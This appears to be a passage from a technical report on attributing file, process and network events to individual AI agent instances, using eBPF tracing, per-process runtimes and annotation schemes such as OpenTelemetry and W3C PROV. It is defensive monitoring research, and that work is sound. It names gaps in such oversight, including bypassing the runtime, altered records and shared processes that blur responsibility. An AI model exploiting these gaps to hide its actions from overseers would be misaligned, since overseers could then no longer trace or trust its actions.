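Session files help with programs whose traffic is hard to capture or decode. Claude Code and Node.js programs have the encryption library built into their program files, so AgentSight has to find the right functions in each one. The code editor Cursor sends its traffic in a binary format that AgentSight can't turn into model events even after capturing it, so AgentSight reads Cursor's session files instead.

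A component called *agent-session* matches session files to running processes. The source code of version 0.3.3 assigns each match a confidence that depends on the evidence:

| Evidence for the match | Confidence |
|---|---|
| eBPF observed a process in the tree using the session file | 0.95 |
| A process in the tree has the session file open | 0.90 |
| The same process matched this session earlier | 0.70 |
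| The process and session have the same working directory and compatible times | 0.55 |

The developers hard-coded these confidence values, so a value of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of such matches are correct.

The component allows at most one session per process tree and assigns every PID in the tree to that session. If a process has two session files open, the component uses whichever session comes first in its list and leaves the other unmatched. Even if it supported process 4100 and P, R and C each kept a session file, it would assign processes 4100 and 4127 to only one of the three. Its session records have no field for a parent session or a subagent. The description of version 0.5.8 still lists matching process trees to sessions and does not mention subagents.

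Some subagents don't have their own session. For example, *pi dashboard subagents*, an extension for the coding agent Pi, runs each subagent in memory inside the parent process. Matching by session would attribute everything such a subagent did to the parent. AgentSight's companion profiler, *agentpprof*, divides token use and file activity by session and prompt, but not by subagent.

Alibaba Cloud has a different eBPF tool also called AgentSight. Its guide, *How to use AgentSight*, mentions a view of how subagents are connected but does not explain how the tool identifies them. AcTrail, another eBPF tool, has a clearer rule for agents that start other agents as separate processes. It treats a matching command, such as one that starts Claude Code, as only a hint, and requires the new process to send its own model request. This rule could not find R or C because neither started as a new process.

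### When timing fails

Suppose *n* agents run in one process and each receives model replies at random at an average rate *λ*. For any event, an analyst looks for replies in the preceding window of length *w*. The other agents together receive an average of (*n* − 1)*λw* replies in that time. If the replies arrive independently, the chance that the window contains at least one of them is

1 − exp(−(*n* − 1)*λw*).

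With one reply every five seconds for each agent (*λ* = 0.2 per second), the two ends of AgentSight's range give these chances:

| Agents | 100 ms window | 500 ms window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 18% |
| 6 | 10% | 39% |
| 20 | 32% | 85% |

The calculation assumes that all agents receive replies at the same constant rate, that each reply arrives at a single instant, and that the other agents' replies are unrelated to the event. Collisions would be rarer if agents waited longer for the model. With 20 agents each receiving one reply every 30 seconds, the chance that another agent's reply falls within the 500 ms window drops to 27%. But a planner often starts several subagents together, so their replies may come in bursts and collide more often than the formula predicts.

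If another agent's reply also falls in the window, the match is ambiguous, but the analyst may still guess correctly by choosing the latest reply. This guess is wrong only if another reply arrived between the event and the reply that caused it. If the runtime acts 50 ms after each reply, the chance of that is about 2% with 3 agents and 17% with 20.

Delays cause a worse problem. Suppose R's command needs a user's approval, which takes ten seconds. R's reply is then outside the window, and R usually receives no other reply while it waits, so a reply in the window usually belongs to another agent. With 3 agents and a 500 ms window, the window has an 82% chance of being empty and a 16% chance of containing exactly one reply, in which case the analyst would see a clear match, but to the wrong agent. With 20 agents, the chance of exactly one reply rises to 28%, and there is a 57% chance of several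 replies, all from the wrong agents.

A longer window would include R's reply, but also many others. Even with only 3 agents, a ten-second window has a 98% chance of including a reply to another agent. To keep that chance below 5%, the window would have to be at most 128 ms for 3 agents and about 13 ms for 20. Timing alone is therefore useful only when few agents are active and the runtime acts on each reply almost immediately.

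### What argument matching adds

Suppose replies to both R and C arrived in the half-second before e4, when process 4100 started the test run. R's reply contained a request for a container, and C's contained a request to run `pytest tests/report`. The kernel recorded that command in the arguments of process 4127, so the analyst can match C's reply to e4. Arguments can also connect events that are far apart in time. If only one reply contained a request for the runtime to write report.md, that reply is the likely cause of e7, even if the write happened a minute later.

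The benefit depends on how distinctive the argument is. If a fraction *q* of replies contain the same argument, the rate of competing replies falls from *λ* to *qλ*. With 20 agents, a 500 ms window and a command that appears in one reply in 50, the chance of a competing reply drops from 85% to under 4%. Widening the window to a minute for the same command raises the chance to 99%.

This calculation assumes that agents choose their commands independently, but agents working on the same project often run the same ones. If R and C both ask for `pytest` within a second of each other, each process's arguments match both replies. Separate working directories could still distinguish the two test runs, but two agents in the same directory would leave nearly identical records.

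Some actions have arguments that never appeared in a reply. A model may ask for `make test`, which starts a compiler that opens hundreds of files. Process descent covers these file opens because the compiler runs under the test process, but it does not help with events inside process 4100. For example, R might call a tool named `load_customers` whose code contains the path customers.csv. The reply then contains only the tool's name, and the kernel records only the path. Programs also change arguments before using them, as when a shell expands `*.csv` into a list of filenames.

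Delayed actions can have the same problem. A command may schedule a nightly job that writes a file named after the date. An analyst can match the model's reply to the command that created the job, but not directly to the files the job writes later.

A match can also be a coincidence. R's reply might mention settings.yaml in a sentence about the project just before the runtime reads that file for C. Searching only the tool calls in each reply would prevent this error.

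### Telling conversations apart in the traffic

Linking an event to a reply identifies the agent only if the analyst knows which agent received the reply. R and C share an encrypted connection, so the kernel's record does not show which of them received it, but AgentSight's probes copy the text itself. The analyst can often use the prompts and tool-call identifiers in that text to separate the conversations.

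When a model service keeps no conversation state, the runtime resends the earlier messages with each request, so consecutive requests from one agent begin with the same text. NVIDIA's *Replaying Agentic Coding Sessions with Weka Traces* describes a benchmarking tool that relies on this. Each request in its recordings has a list of identifiers for blocks of the context, and the tool compares the beginnings of these lists to separate parent agents' requests from those of subagents. An analyst could compare captured prompts in the same way.

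Tool-call identifiers give a more direct link. The model service normally gives each tool call an ID, and the runtime returns that ID with the result. If R's reply contains the ID `call_17` and a later request contains the result of `call_17`, the two belong to the same conversation, however much time passed between them.

The reply and the later request also limit when the action could have happened. A tool normally runs after the reply arrives and before the runtime sends its result, so this interval would include R's command even after a ten-second wait for approval. But the interval can be long, and other agents may have tool calls waiting at the same time. If each agent has a call in progress 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one other agent does too is

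1 − 0.7^(*n* − 1),

which is 51% for 3 agents and 99.9% for 20. The intervals therefore give a candidate set, and the analyst still needs arguments to choose from it.

The tool call's result may help when the file's path does not appear in the reply. For example, if the result of `load_customers` contains rows from customers.csv, the analyst has good evidence that the runtime read the file for R. Zheng and colleagues do not describe using tool-call IDs or results in this way, so the accuracy of this method is unknown.

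The kernel does not record these IDs. *Auditing MCP*, a set of slides from MCP Dev Summit, gives an example involving tools that agents reach through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server with PID 12345 handles request `req-42` and starts process 12400, which opens `/etc/passwd`. The kernel records the file access under PID 12400 but does not record `req-42`. If the server was handling several requests at once, the analyst faces the same ambiguity as at e4.

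Grouping the traffic into conversations can also give the wrong number of agent instances. When a conversation becomes too long, the runtime may replace its older messages with a summary. This removes the shared text and old IDs, so one instance can look like two. A new instance that resumes a saved conversation looks like the old one. Even a correct grouping doesn't name the instance unless the prompt includes a name. The analyst may be able to identify C by finding a conversation whose first prompt contains the task that P assigned to C.

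Some hosted services include the missing agent identity in their traffic. Anthropic's *Listar eventos*, a reference page for its hosted agents, describes an event that approves or denies a tool call. The event contains the tool call's ID and, where relevant, the subagent's thread. An analyst who captured this traffic would not have to infer the subagent from the text. But process 4100 runs its own control loops, so it would not use these events.

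Apache SkyWalking's *Unified Conversation Model*, a design for recording agent activity, requires the application, or an adapter that reads its data, to supply conversation identities. It forbids inferring them or grouping records because their times are close. It labels links between individual records as exact matches, strong inferences, ambiguous matches, conflicts or unresolved cases. An investigator with only captured traffic cannot follow the rule about identities but can still use the labels. A reply and a request with the same tool-call ID would normally be an exact match. The link between e4 and the only reply that asked for `pytest tests/report` would be a strong inference. If R and C had both asked for that command, the investigator should leave e4 unresolved.

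## Giving each agent its own process

If P, R and C ran in separate processes, an investigator would not have to infer which of them started the test run at e4. The kernel already distinguishes processes, so developers can remove much of the mismatch by running each agent instance in its own process.

### The Quine runtime

Hao Ke's *Quine*, from March 2026, describes a working runtime of this kind. Every agent is a process that runs the same program, and an agent delegates work by starting further copies of it. Ke maps the parts of an agent to features of POSIX, the standard interface of Unix-like systems:

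| Part of the agent | Process feature |
|---|---|
| Identity | PID |
| Task, or "mission" | Command-line arguments |
| Input material | Standard input |
| Result | Standard output |
| Diagnostics | Standard error |
| Outcome | Exit status, with 0 for success |
| Current context | Process memory |
| Notes that outlast the context | Environment variables and files |

The model can request four tools. `sh` runs a shell command, `fork` starts agents with new missions, `exec` replaces the running program, and `exit` ends the agent.

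The implementation has about 5,700 lines of code, of which 2,600 handle connections to model providers. In one trial, an agent had eight turns to find unusual content among 1,000 files. It started 10 agents, and some of those started 25 more, which made a tree of 36 agents on three levels. Ke offers such trials as evidence that the design works, but explicitly does not claim that it improves task performance.

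The mission is especially useful for provenance because a recorder that keeps full command-line arguments would capture the task of each of the 36 agents and the PID of the parent that assigned it. If the agents shared a runtime process, the kernel would record none of this. However, Linux normally lets other users of a machine read a process's arguments, so a mission should not contain secrets.

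### The worked example in three processes

Suppose P keeps PID 4100 and starts R as process 4101 and C as process 4102. The eight events now look like this:

| Event | Kernel's account | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 4101 reads customers.csv | R read it |
| e2 | 4102 reads settings.yaml | C read it |
| e3 | 4101 and 4102 each exchange data with the model service on their own sockets | How much data each agent exchanged |
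| e4 | 4102 starts 4127 | C started the test run |
| e5 | 4101 sends data to the daemon's socket | R contacted the daemon, for an unknown purpose |
| e6 | 4203 writes result.json | Some client of the daemon is responsible |
| e7 | 4102 writes report.md | C wrote it |
| e8 | 4101 sends data to a remote address | R contacted some remote program |

The candidate set for each of the three processes now has one member. The runtime in 4102 may still save session files, but only for C.

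Under the conservative rule, report.md depends on settings.yaml, C's model traffic and whatever P supplied when it started C, but no longer on customers.csv. The earlier pair of runs with identical records relied on R passing a customer's name to C in memory, which separate processes cannot do by default. R would have to use a file, a pipe, a socket or shared memory. A complete record contains every transfer through the first three. For shared memory it contains only the setup, but an investigator can still see from this that data could have passed.

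If the recorder represents the model service's address as a single node, R's request and the later reply to C form a path from customers.csv to report.md, as they did with the shared socket. Using a separate node for each connection avoids this.

Separate processes also make captured model traffic easier to use. Text that AgentSight copies from process 4102 belongs to C, so an analyst needs timing and arguments only to choose among C's replies.

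Events e5 and e6 remain unresolved because the container's processes still descend from the container services. R could avoid the daemon by creating the sandbox itself. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that forks a child, restricts its access to files and the network, and only then runs the command. The process that writes result.json would then be a descendant of 4101. However, Sandlock's supervisor runs in the parent and carries out some network operations for the child, so the record would show the parent's PID for those operations. This is harmless if the parent is 4101, which works only for R, but if the parent is a shared runtime process, the record again wouldn't show which agent was responsible. For hostile code from several customers, Wang and Zheng recommend a virtual machine over their own tool.

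At e8, the investigator knows that R sent the request but not which remote agent handled it. If S's operator also runs one agent per process, and S's process accepts the connection itself, a successful match leaves one possible pair of agents instead of the earlier 30. If a front-end server accepted requests for ten agents, a match would leave ten possible pairs.

### What a PID leaves out

A PID can outlast an agent's context. When the context fills up, a Quine agent can save notes in environment variables and call exec on its own program. The call clears the conversation from memory but keeps the PID, parent process and environment variables. In one of Ke's trials, an agent read 178,000 tokens and renewed itself nine times, so one PID covered ten successive contexts.

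Ke treats this as one continuing agent. Someone who defines an instance by its context could count ten instances. Either way, the kernel records each exec, and an analyst can divide the process's history at those points. The analyst then has to treat the saved notes, open files and anything the agent wrote to disk as links from one stretch to the next. A recorder that captures the environment at each exec would also save the text of the notes. Quine's exec can also start an ordinary program, such as a compiler, in which case the PID continues after the agent has ended.

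PIDs also have no meaning on other machines. S might have PID 4101 on its own host, and after a restart either host could assign that number to an unrelated program. A log that covers several machines must record at least the machine, the boot and the process's start time along with the PID. *Quine* covers agents on one machine and leaves composition across machines to future work.

The record also omits the reasons for an action, because the model's reasoning takes place at the provider and C's context is in the memory of process 4102.

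Messages between agents do become visible, since they now pass through pipes, sockets or files, but their meaning does not. This can bring back the dependence explosion. Take the earlier calculation with 20 agents and give each agent its own process. Each reads 10 files, sends the planner the word "done" and waits. Once the planner has heard from all 20, it tells them to start writing, and each writes 5 files. A path now leads from every read, through the planner, to every write. The conservative rule gives

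200 × 100 = 20,000 links,

the same number as in a single process, although the agents exchanged nothing except signals to proceed. Message sizes can help here, because four bytes cannot hold a customer list, although they can still carry an instruction.

Sandlock can connect processes by pipes and give each one different permissions, so that the process that reads private data has no network access. Wang and Zheng note that it does not control what passes through the pipes, and that a compromised process can still influence the next one through the data it sends.

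### Containers and control groups

Many platforms already isolate agents, but usually in units larger than one process per instance. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes cloud services that run each agent task in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Inside the microVM, a parent agent and its subagents share the runtime's memory. The microVM therefore identifies the task but does not distinguish P, R and C. A container around process 4100 would have the same limitation.

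Other platforms isolate only the tools. *Quine* gives OpenHands and two other coding agents as examples. Their shell commands run in a sandbox, while the control loop stays in a controller process that may host several agents. If each agent has its own sandbox, an investigator can attribute the commands to an agent, but not the file operations that the controller performs.

Even a sandbox created for one agent may later be used by another. Anthropic first ran its hosted agents with the control loop, session log and tools in one container. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, it later moved the loop and log out, partly because the whole session was lost if the container failed. The loop now treats a container as a tool, and agents can pass containers to one another. An investigator would therefore need to know when each agent held the container, as well as which agent first requested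 it.

A control group can mark a smaller unit. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, create a new one for each shell command an agent runs. A wrapper around `bash` creates the group, moves the command into it and removes the group when the command exits. They built this to limit memory and processor use, but it would also help with attribution. Child processes join their parent's group and stay there even if the parent exits. The web server that C's test run left behind would therefore still belong to the test run's group after Linux gave it a new parent.

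The group's name contains a PID and a time but no agent identifier. In process 4100, the name would distinguish the test run from other commands but would not link it to C, unless the runtime added C's identifier. The wrapper also misses e1, e2 and e7, because the runtime performs those file operations without starting a command.

Wang and Zheng's *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes another unit, the "branch context", for agents that try several solutions in parallel. It gives the processes of each attempt a private view of the files. The first successful attempt saves its changes, and the system invalidates the others. Branch contexts record which attempt produced a file, but because one agent can have many of them, each would still need a link to its agent.

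### Start-up time and memory

Starting a process is cheap compared with waiting for a model. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng compare these approximate start-up times:

| Isolation method | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or Bubblewrap, two other process sandboxes | 30 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms |
| gVisor, a sandbox with its own substitute kernel | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |

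Of the methods in the table, they measured only Sandlock and Docker. Docker, running in its ordinary mode with administrator rights, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command.

Any of these delays is small for an agent that runs for several minutes, but they matter more when they recur with every tool call. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new Docker container, would spend about 9 seconds of each minute on startup, compared with 0.2 seconds using Sandlock.

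Realistic containers can take much longer to prepare. Zheng and colleagues ran 144 programming tasks with Claude Code, each in its own container, and setup took 31 to 48% of the total time even without the download. Most of the delay came from adjusting file ownership in images of 2.9 to 17.3 GB. When Anthropic kept the control loop inside the container, the model couldn't begin a session until setup finished. Anthropic reports that after it moved the loop out of the container, the median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile by more than 90%.

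Separate processes also use extra memory for as long as they run. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Claude Code used about 185 MB before its tools added anything, so 64 agents would need about 12 GB, or 9% of the test machine's 128 GB. Tools commonly raised an agent's use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, but commands such as test runs need that memory whether or not the agents share a process. Zheng and colleagues did not test several agents in one process, but an agent in a shared process also needs memory for its context, so 185 MB is best treated as a rough upper limit on the extra memory needed to separate an agent.

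Large operators have shown that one sandbox per task is practical, with some engineering. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that single machines in DeepSeek's training system have run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. About 90% of these sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. Loading images was harder. A test with 8,192 containers on ten machines took over an hour when each container downloaded its whole image, and about 35 minutes when it fetched only the parts it used. DeepSeek reuses containers for short, independent jobs and tries to clean up between them, so one container serves many tasks in turn.

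Operators can also recover memory from waiting agents. Wu and colleagues move the runtime's memory to disk during long model calls and discard a tool's memory when the tool exits. In six recorded tasks on each of three coding agents, this cut memory use by 34 to 45% and increased the runtime's working time by 1 to 5%.

### The case for a shared process

A shared process still has advantages. Adding an agent to a running program can take little more than creating an object. Agents in the same process can pass each other complex data directly, while separate processes have to convert it to bytes and back. Agents that share a process can also share a pool of model connections and enforce a common limit on requests. Ke grants that frameworks of this kind offer more flexibility and faster development.

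Shared caches may save the most memory. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, studied agents that answer questions from a large collection of text. All requests used one tool container, which kept a single copy of the search index in memory. The coding agents in the study each had a separate container because they changed files and ran programs.

Separate processes can keep some of this saving. Sandlock can load data once and then fork about 1,900 workers a second, which share the memory until one of them changes it. Python benefits less than other languages because its memory management writes to objects even when a program only reads them. Agents can also query a common search server, as in Choi and colleagues' setup. But if R sends that server a query and C later receives an answer, the conservative rule links C to everything R had read before the query, so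 the server creates false links as process 4100 did.

An operator who needs to show where customer data went can probably justify a few hundred megabytes per agent. Some frameworks, such as AutoGen with its distributed runtime, make the change fairly easy. Separating only the agents that handle sensitive files may be enough. If R has its own process while P and C share one, the record can still rule out customers.csv as a source of report.md, provided that R sends nothing to the shared process before e7. If R reports back to P before then, the record can no longer rule out customers.csv, because the kernel cannot distinguish P's memory from C's.

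## What the application has to record

Even when each agent has its own process, the kernel's record does not include who told C to write report.md or what C's context contained. The runtime has this information while it runs. Developers can make the runtime write annotations, which are statements that link a recorded event to the agent instance that caused it.

Runtimes often log a lot but still omit these facts, so it helps to know which fields are essential. A field is essential if two runs could have the same kernel record and the same annotations in every other field, yet some question about the agents would have a different answer for each run. The earlier pair of runs, one in which R passed a customer's name to C and one in which it did not, shows that a record of messages is essential.

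### Nine fields

Applying this test to the facts that the kernel's record loses gives nine fields.

| Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Instance identifier, never reused | Did one instance do both of these things, or did two? |
| Parent instance and spawning event | Who started this instance, and for which task? |
| Agent definition and version | Which instructions and tools did the instance have? |
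| Host, PID and process start time | Which process in the kernel's record do the annotations describe? |
| Intervals of activity in that process | Which instance read or wrote this file inside a shared process? |
| Tool-call identifier, with the child process, container or remote request it produced | Which request led to this work outside the process? |
| Inputs that entered the context | What information did the model have when it requested the action? |
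| Messages between instances | Could data have passed from one instance to another in memory? |
| Resumption and end | Did an old run continue or a new one begin, and when did it stop acting? |

Names are a poor substitute for the first field. Suppose the runtime calls R "researcher" and, after R ends, starts another instance with the same name. If the log records that "researcher" read customers.csv in the morning and sent a file to a supplier in the afternoon, a reader can't tell whether one instance did both or each did one. Random 128-bit identifiers prevent this confusion without coordination between machines. Among *n* of them, the chance of any repeat is about *n*²/2¹²⁹, or roughly 10⁻²¹ for a billion instances.

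The parent's identifier alone would not show which task an instance belonged to. P might start R for one user's request and C for another's, and the spawning event distinguishes the two. P has no parent instance, so its entry should identify the user request or scheduled job that started it.

The definition's version matters when a developer finds a mistake in an agent's instructions. If version 1.4 told the agent to copy raw customer records into its results, the company needs a list of every instance that ran version 1.4. The kernel may have recorded that the runtime read a configuration file, but not which definition in that file the runtime used for R.

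Intervals showing only that R and C both existed in process 4100 from 10:00 to 10:05 are too coarse to narrow the candidates for e7. Each interval therefore has to identify a thread and cover only time when that thread was working for the instance. The switch markers described earlier for execution units would supply these intervals.

Even with such intervals, the tool-call entry for e4 is needed to identify which of C's requests led to the test run. The interval shows only that process 4100 was working for C when it started the run. It also cannot connect R to its container, so the runtime has to record the container's ID as well.

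The kernel's record of file reads can differ from what entered the context. A tool may read a 10,000-line file and return only the line count, and a page that the provider fetched can enter the context without any local read. For each input, the runtime should record its source, a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content) and any change the runtime made, such as cutting the text. When the runtime replaces old messages with a summary, it should list the summary as a new input and the old messages as its sources.

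These entries need little space if the runtime records only changes. If an instance runs for *T* turns and adds *m* inputs in each, listing the whole context at every turn takes *mT*(*T* + 1)/2 entries, while listing only the additions takes *mT*. With 100 turns and three inputs per turn, the full listings take 15,150 entries. The record of changes takes 300, plus one for each input the runtime removes.

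Messages and inputs overlap because most messages enter the receiver's context. A runtime could store both in one list if every entry included its sender. The list would still need entries for data that goes straight to another agent's tool and never enters a context.

The last field shows whether a process that loads saved state is continuing a run or beginning a new one, as when process 5230 loads R's saved state the morning after e8. If the run continues, the runtime keeps R's identifier and adds an entry for the new process. If a new run begins, the runtime creates a new identifier and records the old conversation as an input. The end entry should record when the last work the instance requested finished, because the instance belongs in the candidate set until then.

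### The records for R and C

Both agents in the table below run on the main thread of process 4100, whose thread identifier is also 4100. The identifiers are invented, and the context entries omit the model's replies and short status messages.

| Field | R | C |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | r-7f3a | c-21be |
| Parent and spawning event | p-90d4, call_02 | p-90d4, call_03 |
| Definition and version | researcher, 1.4 | coder, 2.1 |
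| Process | host-a, PID 4100, started 09:12:03.417 | host-a, PID 4100, started 09:12:03.417 |
| Active on thread 4100 | During e1, e5 and e8, and with C during e3 | During e2, e4 and e7, and with R during e3 |
| Tool calls | call_11: read customers.csv; call_12: container k-58; call_13: request q-55 to S | call_21: read settings.yaml; call_22: process 4127, started 10:04:11.902; call_23: write report.md |
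| Inputs to the context | P's assignment; all of customers.csv | P's assignment; all of settings.yaml |
| Messages | m-1 from P; m-3 to S, in q-55 | m-2 from P |
| Resumption and end | New run, active after e8 | New run, ended after e7 |

To trace report.md, an investigator finds the thread and time of e7 in the kernel's record. That thread and time fall in one of C's intervals, so C wrote the file. C's context entries list settings.yaml but not customers.csv, and C received no message from R. Information from customers.csv could still have reached C through P if R reported to P before P wrote C's assignment, so the investigator also has to check P's record.

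For result.json, the path starts from process 4203 and leads to container k-58, then to R's call_12, and from R to P.

The conclusion that no customer data reached C depends on a complete log. The runtime can number each instance's entries consecutively, so that a gap reveals a lost entry. Numbering doesn't reveal a transfer that the runtime didn't detect, such as one through a variable that two tools share.

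The timing of an entry also matters. If the runtime records call_22 only after the test run has started, a crash in between leaves process 4127 in the kernel's record with no record of which agent instance requested it. An entry written beforehand may lack the child's PID, but it shows that C had asked for a test run.

### OpenTelemetry's agent spans

Many frameworks already report some of these fields through OpenTelemetry, the open-source project whose draft conventions for agents were mentioned earlier. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation and includes a start time, an end time, an identifier and usually the identifier of a parent span. The conventions define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, calling a model and executing a tool.

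The agent identifier, `gen_ai.agent.id`, may identify an agent's definition rather than a running instance, although it sounds like the first of the nine fields. OpenTelemetry describes it as "the unique identifier of the GenAI agent" without specifying which is meant. The example value starts with `asst_`, the prefix that OpenAI's Assistants service used for stored assistants. These were reusable configurations that could each serve many conversations, so the example identifies a definition. The conventions also have separate spans for creating and invoking an agent, which suggests that an agent persists between invocations.

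TinyFish also reads the agent's identifier, name and version as identifying the software that ran. But the wording allows a developer to put an instance identifier in the identifier field. Two applications could follow the conventions and still use the field differently, so an investigator should find out how the application assigns the value before relying on it.

The conversation identifier, which OpenTelemetry defines as identifying a conversation, session or thread, comes closer to identifying a run. But a resumed conversation can span two instances, and several instances can belong to one conversation. Honeycomb, whose software displays such traces, uses the identifier to group all the spans of an agent conversation and asks developers to give each agent in a multi-agent workflow a unique name. If P, R and C worked on one request, they could all carry the same conversation identifier.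 Unique names would then distinguish R from C, but two instances of the same definition would share a name unless the developer gave them different ones.

The best candidate for an instance identifier is the identifier of the agent-invocation span. If one span covers R's whole run, its identifier distinguishes R from every other instance, and its parent span can lead back to P. This fails when an instance handles several invocations, because each invocation has its own span. A chat agent that waits for a user between tasks may work this way.

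An invocation span also lasts too long to show when an agent was active. R's and C's spans include the time each agent spends waiting. They overlap for most of the example, and neither shows which agent process 4100 was working for at e7. Tool-execution spans are shorter, and if only C had a tool running at e7, that tool's span would identify C. But tool executions can overlap too.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes that these spans can carry, including a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. It also distinguishes three types of tool: a "function", which the client runs, such as C's test command; an "extension", which calls outside services from the agent's side; and a "datastore", which gives the agent data to query. For a remote agent, the tool's type helps an investigator decide whether to expect a matching event in the local kernel's record. The list has no attribute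 for the PID of a process that a tool started. OpenTelemetry's general conventions cover the host, PID and creation time of the process that reports a span, but that PID here would be 4100, not 4127.

### Remote and in-process agents

In OpenTelemetry, a span for invoking an agent that runs as a remote service has the kind `CLIENT`, and a span for invoking one that runs in the caller's process can have the kind `INTERNAL`. P's spans for invoking R and C would be `INTERNAL`, and R's span for invoking S would be `CLIENT`. An investigator would then know to look for R's and C's file operations under PID 4100, and to ask another operator about S.

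However, the earlier wording recommends `CLIENT` when the agent "usually runs" in a different process, so the span kind may reflect what the developer expected rather than what happened in a particular run. With AutoGen, for example, the span kind may be wrong if the instrumentation doesn't check whether the standalone or the distributed runtime is in use. Recording a PID and start time for each instance would show whether the agent ran in a different process.

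OpenTelemetry later replaced the single invocation span with separate client and internal versions and added a span for workflows. The database company Greptime (2026) dates both changes to version 1.41 and notes that the conventions were still in "Development", the status for unfinished work, in May. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that version 1.42.0 of the core conventions moved the generative-AI part to its own repository in June. That repository had no official release by August 21 and still had Development status. OpenTelemetry no longer maintains the old page, according to the notice there, *Moved*.

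Although the move does not mean that OpenTelemetry has abandoned the attributes, it makes old logs harder to read. Version 1.37 had already replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, for example, so a search for the new name misses spans from older software. An application that keeps traces for later investigations should store the version of the conventions with them.

Coverage will also vary between applications because, as Wang notes, agent spans appear only if the framework or its instrumentation produces them. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes the work each new framework requires: finding places to attach the instrumentation, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do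 much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

Hosted services are starting to supply traces themselves. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta of OpenTelemetry export for direct model calls and the agents it hosts. For a hosted agent, such traces could describe work that the customer's kernel does not record.

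### Delegation in W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

OpenTelemetry grew out of tools for finding faults in software. W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a general standard for describing where things came from. Its three main types are entities, which are things such as files; activities, which happen over a period of time; and agents, which bear some responsibility for activities. An agent in this sense can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

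Much of the worked example fits these types directly. Writing report.md is an activity, report.md is the entity it generated, and C is the agent associated with the activity. PROV can also attach a plan to that association, and the agent definition fits naturally as that plan.

PROV's `actedOnBehalfOf` relation expresses the "for" that is missing from the kernel's account. It connects a delegate to the agent on whose behalf the delegate acted, and it can specify an activity:

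actedOnBehalfOf(S, R, *a*),

where *a* is the work that S did after e8. A similar statement connects R to P. The activity is optional in PROV but important here. A general statement that the web server left behind by C's test run acted for C, for example, would be wrong for the requests it later answered for R.

The relation records responsibility but does not record permission. TinyFish makes a related criticism of OpenTelemetry's conventions, which have no attribute for who authorised an agent or whether a person approved a tool call. The nine fields also lack this information. They can show that P started R and that R sent the request to S, but an investigator needs a separate record of permissions and approvals to tell whether R was allowed to send customer data.

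PROV also does not require any of the nine fields. One developer can record an identifier and a PID for every instance while another omits both, and both records are valid PROV. Developers can also describe a run of C as an agent, because it is responsible for actions, or as an activity, because it starts and ends. An organisation would have to choose one convention before it could combine records from several applications.

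Souza and colleagues made some of these choices for language-model agents in scientific workflows when they proposed PROV-AGENT in 2025. It adds types for AI agents, tool executions, model invocations, prompts and responses to PROV's general ones. A record can then connect a tool execution to the model invocation that informed it, and that invocation to its prompt. Such a record would cover much of what an investigator would want to know about call_23. But it describes the workflow's own operations, so a developer would still have to add the intervals and child processes that connect them to a kernel's record.

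### Causal links in Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* goes furthest towards connecting a model's request to its effect on the system. Its runtime keeps a tree of records for each protected operation, with typed links from the model call to the tool call, then to the runtime's lowest-level operation, and finally to the effect on an outside provider. Outside providers include the file system and the shell as well as remote services. The records also include permissions, human approvals and resource use, so investigators can use them to answer some of the questions about authorisation that OpenTelemetry's attributes leave open.

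If C's test run went through this runtime, it would follow these steps:

1. The runtime identifies the requesting instance and the command, and checks the request against its rules.
2. It stores the intended action and links it to the operation's record.
3. It checks the permissions again and starts the command.
4. It records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, along with the remaining links.

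If the runtime crashes between the third and fourth steps, it treats the command's outcome as unknown after restarting and does not repeat the command. This rule is sensible for lineage as well as safety, because assuming the command failed would leave a real test run without a recorded cause. A kernel record could help by showing whether process 4127 had started.

*Agent libOS* also checks whether every link that an operation requires is present, so an investigator can tell a complete chain from one with a missing piece. Ordinary logs rarely allow this. A complete chain doesn't prove that the records are true or that the model reasoned correctly. An administrator with database access could alter the records, and actions that bypass the runtime produce no links.

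The system calls its agent instances "processes", but they belong to the runtime, not the operating system. Each has its own identifier, lifecycle, message queue and list of children. When the runtime forks a saved checkpoint, it gives the copies new identifiers, so they cannot be confused with the originals. The typed links do not include the host's PID or the process's start time, so an investigator would have to match the records to the kernel's by time and arguments.

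The paper reports that all 33 tasks in its main test met their success and safety criteria, with no unauthorised effects among 119 checks. These results concern access control and don't measure how often the links would lead an investigator to the right agent.

The following table compares the four schemes. "Can be added" means that a developer can express the field in the scheme, but the scheme does not call for it.

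| Field | OpenTelemetry | W3C PROV | PROV-AGENT | Agent libOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance identifier | Partly: span identifier, if one span covers the run | Can be added | Partly: agent identifier | Covered |
| Parent and spawning event | Partly: parent span | Can be added through delegation and start relations | Can be added | Covered |
| Definition and version | Covered | Can be added as a plan | Can be added | Mostly: the image from which the instance started |
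| Host, PID and start time | Covered for the reporting process by general conventions | Can be added | Can be added | Absent from the typed links |
| Intervals of activity | Partly: spans include waiting | Can be added | Partly: times of operations | Partly: lifecycle and operations |
| Tool call and what it produced | Tool call covered, child PID absent | Can be added | Tool execution covered, child PID can be added | Effect covered, child PID absent |
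| Inputs to the context | Optional | Can be added | Prompts covered | Covered |
| Messages between instances | Partly: if they appear in recorded model input | Can be added | Can be added | Covered |
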